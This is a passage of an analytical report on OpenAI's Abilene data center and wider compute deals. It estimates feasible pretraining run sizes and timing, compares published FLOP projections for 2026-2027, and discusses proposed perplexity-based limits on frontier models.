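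OpenAI loses the most by using the whole campus for one run when it is short of chips for its customers. If it has spare capacity elsewhere, it can serve them from there and lose little.

The failures, the weaker returns from bigger batches and the lost revenue make a 100-day pretraining run on the entire campus unlikely. The chance that OpenAI does one before the end of 2027 is probably below one in five. A run on about half the campus, with the rest doing reinforcement learning, experiments and serving, seems more plausible. Such a run would still reach 1.3e27 FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit at 30% utilisation, more than twice the best guess for Astra.

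### The earliest it could finish

If the last two buildings opened on November 1, 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, a 100-day run on all eight could end no earlier than February 9, 2027. If they opened at the end of November, which fits Oracle's delivery schedule better, the earliest end date would be about March 10. A 180-day run would end in late April at the earliest, or late May with the later opening.

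Reinforcement learning and safety testing would come after that. On a schedule like Astra's, a model pretrained on the whole campus would be unlikely to come out before late spring 2027.

OpenAI could have started a run sooner on fewer chips. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 10, and a 100-day run started on them that day would end on December 19, 2026, with three quarters of the computing of a 100-day run on the whole campus. There is no public evidence that OpenAI started such a run.

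### Spreading a run over several sites

OpenAI could also connect Abilene to another campus for a larger run. Like a group of racks within a campus, each site would hold its own copy of the model and process a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

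Epoch AI worked through a much larger case, a 10 GW run over 23 sites on a 4,800 km fiber network. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about five seconds. If training is to slow by no more than 5%, the sites have to finish each exchange of adjustments within a quarter of a second, which requires links of 6 petabits per second (6 million gigabits). Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

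Abilene and a partner site would need less. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 trillion active parameters might have 70 trillion in total, and the sites have to exchange adjustments for every parameter. At 16 bits each, that is 1.1 petabits in each direction per step. With 18-second steps and the same 5% allowance, the link would have to carry about 1.2 petabits per second. If the sites could send adjustments while still computing, about 60 terabits per second might be enough. Epoch AI assumes equipment that carries about 50 terabits per second over one pair of optical fibers, so the link would need between 2 and 24 pairs.

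Distance is a smaller problem than capacity. A signal takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel 1,500 km of fiber, roughly the distance from Abilene to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and that hardly matters in an 18-second training step.

Reinforcement learning can use far slower links. A site that only generates attempts has to receive an updated copy of the model from time to time and send back text, which takes up little space. Sending 70 trillion parameters every ten minutes, at 8 bits per parameter, would take just under 1 terabit per second, about a thousandth of the speed needed for pretraining without overlap.

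Even that is well beyond ordinary internet connections. Home users can typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, and Epoch AI doubts that projects using such connections will gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. Large companies lay or lease their own fiber instead. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of fiber deals to connect its data centers. He says the actions of Microsoft and OpenAI suggest they know how to train across several data centers.

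Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure, construction across state lines needs many permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the links allow. For pretraining, OpenAI would have reason to connect Abilene to another site mainly if it wanted a run too large for the eight buildings and a bigger campus wasn't ready yet. It could connect sites much sooner for reinforcement learning, because a second site can generate more attempts without having to stay synchronized with the first.

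## What analysts projected for the largest runs of 2026 and 2027

Published projections for the largest training runs of 2026 and 2027 range from under 1e27 FLOP to 2e29, a more than 200-fold gap. Much of the gap exists because some analysts estimated what a company would choose to spend on one model, others what the largest data center could do, and one pair what the United States could do if it pooled most of its AI chips. The lower projections have been the most accurate so far. OpenAI's largest confirmed run, for GPT-6 Astra, probably took around 5e26 FLOP.

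### Estimates built up from chips and power

Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much computation the chips at a planned site could do in three or four months. In late 2024, Nesov expected companies to build 1 GW training systems in 2025 and use them to train models with 5e27 FLOP in 2026. Nesov expected 5 GW systems costing about $150 billion to follow by 2028, or perhaps late 2027, which could train models with 5e28 FLOP.

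The first step came about a year late. Abilene is roughly a 1 GW system, and its last buildings probably opened in November 2026, so OpenAI could not finish a long training run on the whole campus before early 2027.

In 2025 Nesov separately estimated that the roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene's first two buildings could train a model with 1e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2e27 in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, the 16-bit run would take 116 days. Nesov was right about the number of chips but expected them by summer 2025, and the second building took until about December. Astra, the first model that OpenAI says it pretrained on that many chips, was probably trained with about half the projected compute, mainly because its run was probably shorter.

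In 2025, Nesov doubted that anyone would reach 5e28 FLOP in 2027, because Nvidia would have to deliver 30,000 racks of Rubin chips to one customer early that year. He thought 2e28 FLOP more plausible, since a company with $150 billion to spend would have good reason to wait for the improved Rubin Ultra.

Nesov's newest projections, from mid-2026, are much lower. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) puts the largest pretraining run at 1.3e27 FLOP for 2026 models and 6e27 for 2027 models. Both figures assume 8-bit arithmetic, three months of training and 40% utilisation. In 16-bit, the 2027 figure would be about 3e27, less than a sixth of what Nesov had found plausible a year earlier.

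For 2027, Nesov assumes that a leading AI company will have 3 to 4 GW of its own computing at the end of 2026 and will use 1 GW of it for pretraining. The example is Abilene, with 800,000 compute dies, or 400,000 Blackwell GPUs at two dies each. The result matches the 6e27 FLOP that a 100-day run on the whole campus could reach at 35% utilisation, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations use the same chips and nearly the same assumptions.

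The 2026 figure of 1.3e27 FLOP is harder to check. It corresponds to about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra chips. Nesov guesses from the size of the companies' clusters that Anthropic used about that much compute for Claude Mythos 5, and that OpenAI may have done so for GPT-5.5. Applying Nesov's assumptions to Astra's 100,000 GPUs gives 1.6e27 FLOP, three times the best guess for that model. The difference comes entirely from the assumed length of the run, number format and utilisation. OpenAI has disclosed none of these, so the 2026 figure could still turn out to be right.

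Nesov also expects training data to run short in 2027. A run of 6e27 FLOP would ideally train a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters on 350 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes that companies have only about 200 trillion distinct tokens. In Nesov's view, they would probably train a model with 3.8 trillion active parameters on that data about 1.3 times over, which would be less efficient but still possible.

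In December 2025 Lee projected how many GPT-4-sized training runs the largest single data center could support each month. Lee expected Colossus 2 in Tennessee to support more than twice the Atlanta site's 23 runs a month by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to support more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Colossus 2 did become the world's largest AI data center, according to a November 2026 article by Ben Cottier listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Abilene can support about 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month, so if Colossus 2 is larger, Lee's figure of more than 46 for it is at least close.

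At 225 a month, the Wisconsin site could do about 1.5e28 FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit. That is several times what Nesov expects from anyone in 2027, but Lee was measuring what a site could do if it did nothing else. The two figures are also a year apart in practice, because a model that finishes training in 2027 has to use chips already running by early that year.

### Estimates that extend a trend

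In 2024 Epoch AI took the opposite approach. It found that the compute behind the largest models had been growing by about four times a year, and asked whether anything would stop that before 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible by then. It checked the trend against four physical limits:

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 |
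| Power across many sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency, the minimum time for each training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power is the tightest of these constraints. Epoch AI based its estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4e25 FLOP and 27 MW to train. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

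The assumption that runs will last three times as long as Llama's now looks doubtful. Llama's run lasted 72 days, so a run three times as long would take about seven months, and Astra's pretraining probably took no more than three months. If runs stay at Llama's length, a 2e29 FLOP run would need about 17 GW, far more than Epoch AI thought feasible for a single campus.

Epoch AI's analysis was about 2030, but assuming the same growth rate, dividing 2e29 FLOP by four for each year before 2030 gives about 3e27 FLOP for 2027 and 8e26 for 2026. The 2026 figure is well within the uncertainty about Astra, which makes this one of the more accurate projections, even though Epoch AI didn't intend it as a forecast for any one company.

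A second Epoch AI projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), gave slightly faster growth. It modeled the largest run from the money spent on its hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, and a training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The conservative scenario stops at $30 billion because it assumes that companies finish the clusters already under construction and are then disappointed by the results. The aggressive scenario reaches $1 trillion. Epoch AI chose the scenarios to roughly match thirteen staff members' own forecasts of spending in 2028.

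The largest publicly known runs have not kept up with that growth. In September 2025, the largest was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Growth of 4.6 times a year would have brought the largest run to 2.3e27 FLOP by September 2026. Yet in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and the best guess for Astra is about the same size. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seems, because developers now disclose so little that a larger run could easily have gone unrecorded.

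The same model also projects a median of about 30 notable models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. The lack of disclosure affects this count too.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which opened in September 2025, asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 1e27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. In an interview with Transformer that autumn, Josh You of Epoch AI expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. That forecast was too cautious if Nesov is right about Mythos 5, but correct if Astra's 5e26 is typical of the leading companies.

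A training run of 1e27 FLOP is now easily achievable. Half of the Abilene campus could complete one in under 100 days, even in 16-bit precision at 30% utilisation. If no company has already pretrained a model at that scale, there is probably about a 95% chance that one will by the end of 2027.

### What a national project could reach

The highest figure for 2027, 2e29 FLOP, comes from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They estimated how large a training run the US government could do by the end of that year if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of the economy on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Berg and Ho describe the figure as a ceiling, and they neither predict nor recommend such a project.

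Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. First, the Apollo programme cost about 0.8% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that level would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2e29 FLOP, in 8-bit at 40% utilisation. Second, if Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend, the United States would have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. They convert this to 3e29 FLOP over 100 days, but at 40% utilisation those chips would deliver about 1.8e29, which is closer to their headline figure.

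All those chips would need about 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was achievable because companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas plants in 2027 and the government could requisition power from existing ones. Abilene was one of the two sites they suggested. They assumed 3.4 GW was already planned there, but OpenAI's eight buildings and Microsoft's two will come to about 2.1 GW.

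The United States does not appear to have started such a project, so the projection has not been disproved, but it is little help in predicting what will happen in 2027. Even with the chips, the project would have had to make training runs hundreds of times larger in under three years. Berg and Ho point out that developers normally do a series of smaller runs first to find problems, and money can't shorten that work much.

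### Why the figures are so far apart

The table lists the main projections from smallest to largest.

| Projection | Made in | FLOP | Number format | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new run of 1e27 before 2027 | 2025 | Under 1e27 in 2026 | Not stated | What companies would choose |
| Growth of 4x a year | 2024 | 8e26 in 2026, 3e27 in 2027 | Mixed | Continuation of a trend |
| 1 GW for pretraining, as at Abilene | 2026 | 6e27 in 2027 | 8-bit | What a leading company would choose |
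| Largest single site | 2025 | 1.5e28 in 100 days, from end of 2027 | 16-bit | What one site could do |
| 5 GW training system | 2024 | 5e28, late 2027 or 2028 | 16-bit | What one system could do |
| National project | 2025 | 2e29 by end of 2027 | 8-bit | What the United States could do |

The number of chips explains most of the difference between the 6e27 and 2e29 figures. The national project would have 27 million H100e, compared with about one million at Abilene. Some of the national project's chips already exist but belong to competing companies. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling them would by itself make the largest project four or five times bigger.

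Analysts also disagree about how much of its computing power a company would commit to one run. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 analysis that a company might devote as much as 80% of its AI capacity to training when it started a large run. Nesov assumes between a quarter and a third for pretraining, while You told Transformer that tying up even half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company also needs them for users and experiments. This is probably the most important disagreement for OpenAI's 2027 plans, since the company will have far more chips than it will want to use on one model.

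The length of the run matters about as much. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis allowed for two to nine months, while Nesov now assumes three. The choice of number format adds another factor of two on Blackwell chips. Nesov calculates that Rubin chips will be 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so by late 2027 a projection that doesn't specify the format could be ambiguous by more than a factor of four.

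Because these differences multiply, two analysts who agree on how many chips a company owns can still differ by a factor of 18 in their estimates of a run's compute if one assumes twice the arithmetic rate, three times the share of chips and three times the duration.

OpenAI's largest pretraining run in 2027 seems most likely to use between 1e27 and 3e27 FLOP. The trend points to the upper end of that range, and a 100-day run on half of the Abilene campus would be near the lower end. A run of 6e27 FLOP would require the whole campus and nearly everything to go well, and a run above 1e28 FLOP would require a much bigger site or several sites working together.

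### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

Most of these projections assume that companies want larger runs, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation.

The main reason was that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reinforcement learning methods that teach a model to reason before answering. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of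 the older post-training. Epoch AI calls the figures rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or used them on a smaller model until total compute was just as large. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs carefully designed tasks and many trial runs, and both cost more with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

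Chips were also scarce. You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, so a 1e27 run would have used close to half of them for three months. Scarcity is much less of a constraint now that Abilene alone has about 400,000 GPUs, each considerably faster than the ones OpenAI had then.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* offers good evidence against a stronger conclusion that some people drew from GPT-4.5, that pretraining itself had stopped working. It uses Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They were released within eight months of one another, so differences in training methods should be small. The relationship between their pretraining compute and their benchmark scores predicts how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 did at least that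 well. You believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but the model was disappointing mainly because reasoning models had improved faster for less money.

The gains from small increases in post-training compute could not last. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match it after eight months, and each further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to bigger training runs within about a year.

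### Other arguments for a slowdown

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that land rules, energy production and construction times would hold companies back once a single run needed gigawatts. Its author first put the chance of a marked slowdown in the number of GPUs at 33%, then lowered it to 15% after Nesov and others argued that companies could spread a run over several data centers.

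OpenAI did slow down, but it did so with GPT-5, and power was not the main reason. Construction has mattered since then. The Abilene expansion, for example, had to wait for electricity.

The length of runs also limits growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On past trends, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027, after which growth would slow unless companies added chips faster. Astra's run was probably much shorter than nine months, so OpenAI could still train for longer, but it seems to have chosen shorter runs and quicker releases.

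Spending may be the most useful guide to how quickly training runs can grow over the next few years. Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a company to increase its computing tenfold every year, which is unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require a fivefold annual increase, which might be feasible. According to a November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's compute spending is growing by about three times a year. If each dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, as Berg and Ho assume, OpenAI's computing grows by about four times a year and takes about three and a half years to increase a hundredfold. OpenAI can therefore afford to stay on Epoch AI's 2024 trend, but not to go much faster.

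### OpenAI's return to larger pretraining

In 2026 OpenAI did return to larger pretraining, first with GPT-5.5 and then with Astra. The best public evidence of its effect came on November 22, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports measurements of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perfect predictor would score 1, and worse ones score higher. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is 0 for a perfect predictor. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be logarithms, since perplexity cannot be below 1.

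Most of that improvement was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI gained more in the eight months after February than in the previous three years. Raschka (2026) wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that data from inside a closed lab finally supported the view that pretraining had not plateaued.

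Projecting the faster trend into 2027 would probably be a mistake. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was mostly catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, while its research and chip supply kept growing. Once it solved its pretraining problems, around the time of GPT-5.5, it could apply two years of improvements at once and quickly do several larger runs. The five or six months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for that, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months.

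gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits what is known about OpenAI's hardware. If it is right, the backlog is a one-time gain, and further progress will again depend on new chips and new ideas.

The figures also can't show how much compute OpenAI used, because better methods and better data lower the loss, as do larger runs. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more or better code would have a lower loss on it even if its training run were no larger.

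### Limits that could bind before the hardware does

Pachocki published the scores to support a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until they understand their models' behavior well enough. They would also need better tools for monitoring models, according to Stanciuc, and common ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

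On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported continuing to build more capable AI while limiting how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, can exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

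Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would let companies keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

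In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to companies like OpenAI. The estimate could also overstate the slowdown, since companies under a cap would put much more effort into the methods still open to them.

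A perplexity limit would restrict the size of a pretraining run only indirectly. As methods improve, developers can reach the same perplexity with less compute, so the largest run allowed under a fixed limit would shrink over time. If companies set the first limit close to today's best score, OpenAI might reach it using only part of Abilene. It would then have no reason to pretrain on all eight buildings, however well the network worked, and could use the chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and customers instead. A much lower limit might not affect any run the campus can support.

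Companies are unlikely to agree on a limit in time to affect the first possible run on the whole campus, which could finish in February or March 2027. They have not agreed on how to measure it, let alone how high to set it. A limit could matter more for runs that start in the second half of 2027, when larger sites should be available and hardware will be less of a constraint.

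## OpenAI's compute deals beyond Abilene

Abilene provides roughly a sixth of the computing power OpenAI uses. The company rents most of the rest from other cloud companies, and it has announced deals for many times more capacity than it operates today. Many of these deals overlap, so adding up their announced capacities gives a total far above what OpenAI plans to have.

### The size of the whole fleet

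OpenAI had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave these figures in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). They most likely refer to IT power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts them to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e. Power grew about ninefold in those two years and computing power 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. The 90% range for the 2025 figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bills, is close at 1.64 million. The fleet figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the totals by up to 25%.

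OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Tripling for a third year would give 5.7 GW, so these forecasts imply that OpenAI will keep growing at about its past pace.

At the end of 2025, Abilene's first two buildings had 206 MW of IT power, which was 11% of OpenAI's total, but 15% of its computing power, because their chips were newer than the fleet's average. The eight buildings now have 824 MW in total, or 14% to 16% of a fleet of 5 to 6 GW. If OpenAI's suppliers filled this year's new capacity with Blackwell chips, the fleet would now have about 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, of which Abilene would have 15% to 19%. The campus has quadrupled in a year, but the rest of the fleet has grown almost as fast.

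Abilene is still unusual for having so many chips in one place. It ranks second in computing power among the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis.

### Cloud rentals

In a cloud rental, such as Oracle's at Abilene, the cloud company buys and runs the chips and carries most of the debt. OpenAI normally starts paying when it can use the capacity, so a construction delay sets back both the cloud company's income and OpenAI's plans.

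OpenAI's largest compute rental is a $250 billion agreement it signed with Microsoft in October 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that it covers about 7 GW. The contract sets the spending but not the power capacity, so the actual capacity will depend on Microsoft's prices and how long OpenAI keeps each chip.

Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI in addition to Abilene, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). Oracle is to own the chips at four other Stargate sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Epoch AI's estimates for the four add up to 6.9 GW of facility power, or about 5 GW of IT power. The 4.5 GW agreement therefore probably covers these four sites, in which case adding their capacity to the 4.5 GW would count it twice.

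CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, signed contracts with OpenAI in 2025 worth up to $22.4 billion. At the price per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies for Microsoft, the full amount would buy about 0.6 GW. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week of October 2026, and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices, according to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting. If CoreWeave could no longer borrow, OpenAI might lose future capacity, though the chips already installed would presumably keep running under CoreWeave or its creditors.

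In November 2025, Amazon signed its first cloud contract with OpenAI, worth $38 billion over seven years. The two companies expanded it in February 2026, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* reports that this added 2 GW of capacity.

The newest rental is also the best documented. On November 16, 2026, TensorWave, a small cloud company that runs only AMD chips, said it would supply OpenAI with 457 MW for six years. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the chips will go into several American data centers and serve only OpenAI. TensorWave expects to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028.

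### Chip supply deals

A chip supply deal specifies who will make the hardware but usually leaves open where the chips will run and who will buy them. A cloud company may buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI.

The best known of these deals is with Nvidia. In September 2025, the two companies signed a letter of intent for 10 GW of Nvidia systems. OpenAI said that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were deployed, and that the first phase, using Vera Rubin chips, would come online in the second half of 2026. A letter of intent does not oblige either side to complete the deal. Nvidia invested $30 billion in February 2026, well short of the $100 billion.

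OpenAI's October 2025 deal with AMD is for about 6 GW. Fortune (2025) described it as hundreds of thousands of chips. That count is too low for the full deal, because even at 3 kW per chip, 6 GW would run two million chips. It may refer to the early phases.

Also in October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 GW of chips that OpenAI would design, with a term sheet (an outline of the deal that comes before the full contract) for the racks. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI published the first measured performance of its own chip, Jalapeño. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes the chip as part of a strategy of designing hardware around OpenAI's own workloads.

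Cerebras, which makes very large chips that generate text quickly, agreed in January 2026 to provide OpenAI with 750 MW of computing capacity through 2028. This capacity is useful mainly for serving models to users, so it would add little to a pretraining run.

### Site leases

With a site lease, OpenAI rents the building and its power supply and gets the chips under a separate arrangement. This gives OpenAI more control over which hardware goes into the building and when to replace it, but OpenAI still owes rent if it can't fill the space.

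The largest of these deals by far is a 20-year lease that OpenAI signed in August 2026 for a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy, part of SoftBank, will own and run the campus. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports plans for a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 MW should come online in 2028, and construction is to continue through 2032.

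The 10 GW figure is the campus's new energy supply, which would leave about 7 to 8 GW for the chips and network after cooling and electrical losses.

Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of the lease. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant takes it over, and to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy then has to sell the site for less than its value. SB Energy needs the guarantee because it has to build for a tenant that loses money and may change its plans. Nvidia gets a large future customer for its chips in return, but if demand for AI fell, it could lose chip sales and owe money on the guarantee at the same time.

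OpenAI also wants to build a campus near the Georgia coast. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* that the campus, called Project Camellia, would be 3.2 GW and cost $20 billion. That price can't include chips, because a fully equipped site of this size would cost more than $80 billion at the roughly $38 million per megawatt of IT power that Epoch AI uses for Abilene. Within three weeks of that report, Skibell (2026) wrote in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* that the project had run into trouble with utilities.

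### How firm the deals are

| Deal | Announced | Size | How binding | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, cloud | October 2025 | $250 billion, perhaps 7 GW | Purchase commitment | Partly in use |
| Oracle, cloud | July 2025 | 4.5 GW | Signed agreement | Sites under construction |
| CoreWeave, cloud | 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion, perhaps 0.6 GW | Signed contracts | In use, but CoreWeave's finances are strained |
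| Amazon, cloud | November 2025, enlarged February 2026 | 2 GW from the enlargement | Signed contract | Amount in use not public |
| TensorWave, cloud | November 2026 | 457 MW | Six-year contract | First capacity due in first half of 2027 |
| Nvidia, chips | September 2025 | 10 GW | Letter of intent | First phase due by end of 2026 |
| AMD, chips | October 2025 | 6 GW | Multiyear agreement | TensorWave named as a provider |
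| Broadcom, chips | October 2025 | 10 GW | Term sheet for the racks | First results from OpenAI's own chip published |
| Cerebras, chips | January 2026 | 750 MW | Signed agreement | Deliveries due through 2028 |
| SB Energy, site | August 2026 | 10 GW | 20-year lease, partly guaranteed by Nvidia | First 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Georgia, site | July 2026 | 3.2 GW | OpenAI's own plan | Delayed |

The sizes in the table add up to about 54 GW, which far overstates the total capacity because the same gigawatt can be counted more than once. Each working gigawatt needs chips, a building with power, and a company to run it, and OpenAI may announce a separate deal for each.

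TensorWave's 457 MW cloud contract falls under OpenAI's agreement with AMD, so it is already part of that agreement's 6 GW. If the owners of the buildings announce their own leases, the same capacity will be reported a third time. The Ohio campus is a much bigger example of this overlap. The Wall Street Journal reported that it will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, which could well count towards Nvidia's 10 GW.

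The chip deals in the table come to about 27 GW, and the rentals and sites to about 28 GW. If nearly all of those chips went into those buildings, OpenAI would have less than 30 GW. The total is probably somewhat higher than 28 GW, because Microsoft and Amazon can supply chips that no other deal covers. But some of the figures include cooling, and several of the deals may never be completed in full.

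### Ten gigawatts contracted, far fewer running

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI said it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029, adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) clarifies that the total counts signed contracts. The latest operating capacity OpenAI had disclosed was 1.9 GW for its entire fleet, about a fifth of the 10 GW goal.

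The goal had also become easier to meet. In July 2025, OpenAI described its White House commitment as investing $500 billion in 10 GW over four years. By April 2026, it was describing the commitment as "securing" 10 GW, which a company can do by signing contracts. When OpenAI and its partners announced five new sites in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that they had promised to reach the 10 GW target by the end of that year. OpenAI therefore reached the target three years before its original deadline but four months after its more recent one.

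OpenAI described its future capacity in several different terms that month. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI told investors in an early April memo that it had "identified" more than 8 GW and was planning 30 GW by 2030. A source told Kim that the company had "line of sight" on another 14 GW. On April 23, Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) still reported more than 8 GW identified. Six days later, OpenAI had secured more than 10 GW. It may have signed large contracts that week, or the earlier figure may have been a few weeks old. Either way, the 8 GW identified and 14 GW in sight total 22 GW, so in April OpenAI didn't yet know where the last 8 GW of its 2030 plan would come from. The Ohio lease's planned capacity could fill most of that gap, but construction there will run past 2030.

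Reaching 30 GW from about 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 would take growth of a little over 50% a year for four years. That is much slower than OpenAI's earlier tripling, but each year's addition would be far bigger. OpenAI's partners would have to open about 6 GW a year, equal to more than seven campuses the size of Abilene, which took them two and a half years to build.

The nearer target is harder to meet. Quartz (2026) reports that the April memo included a forecast of capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, which Epoch AI interprets as a forecast for 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI has to add about 6.5 GW during 2027. The other Stargate sites will contribute little by then, so most of the new capacity would have to come from Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller cloud companies.

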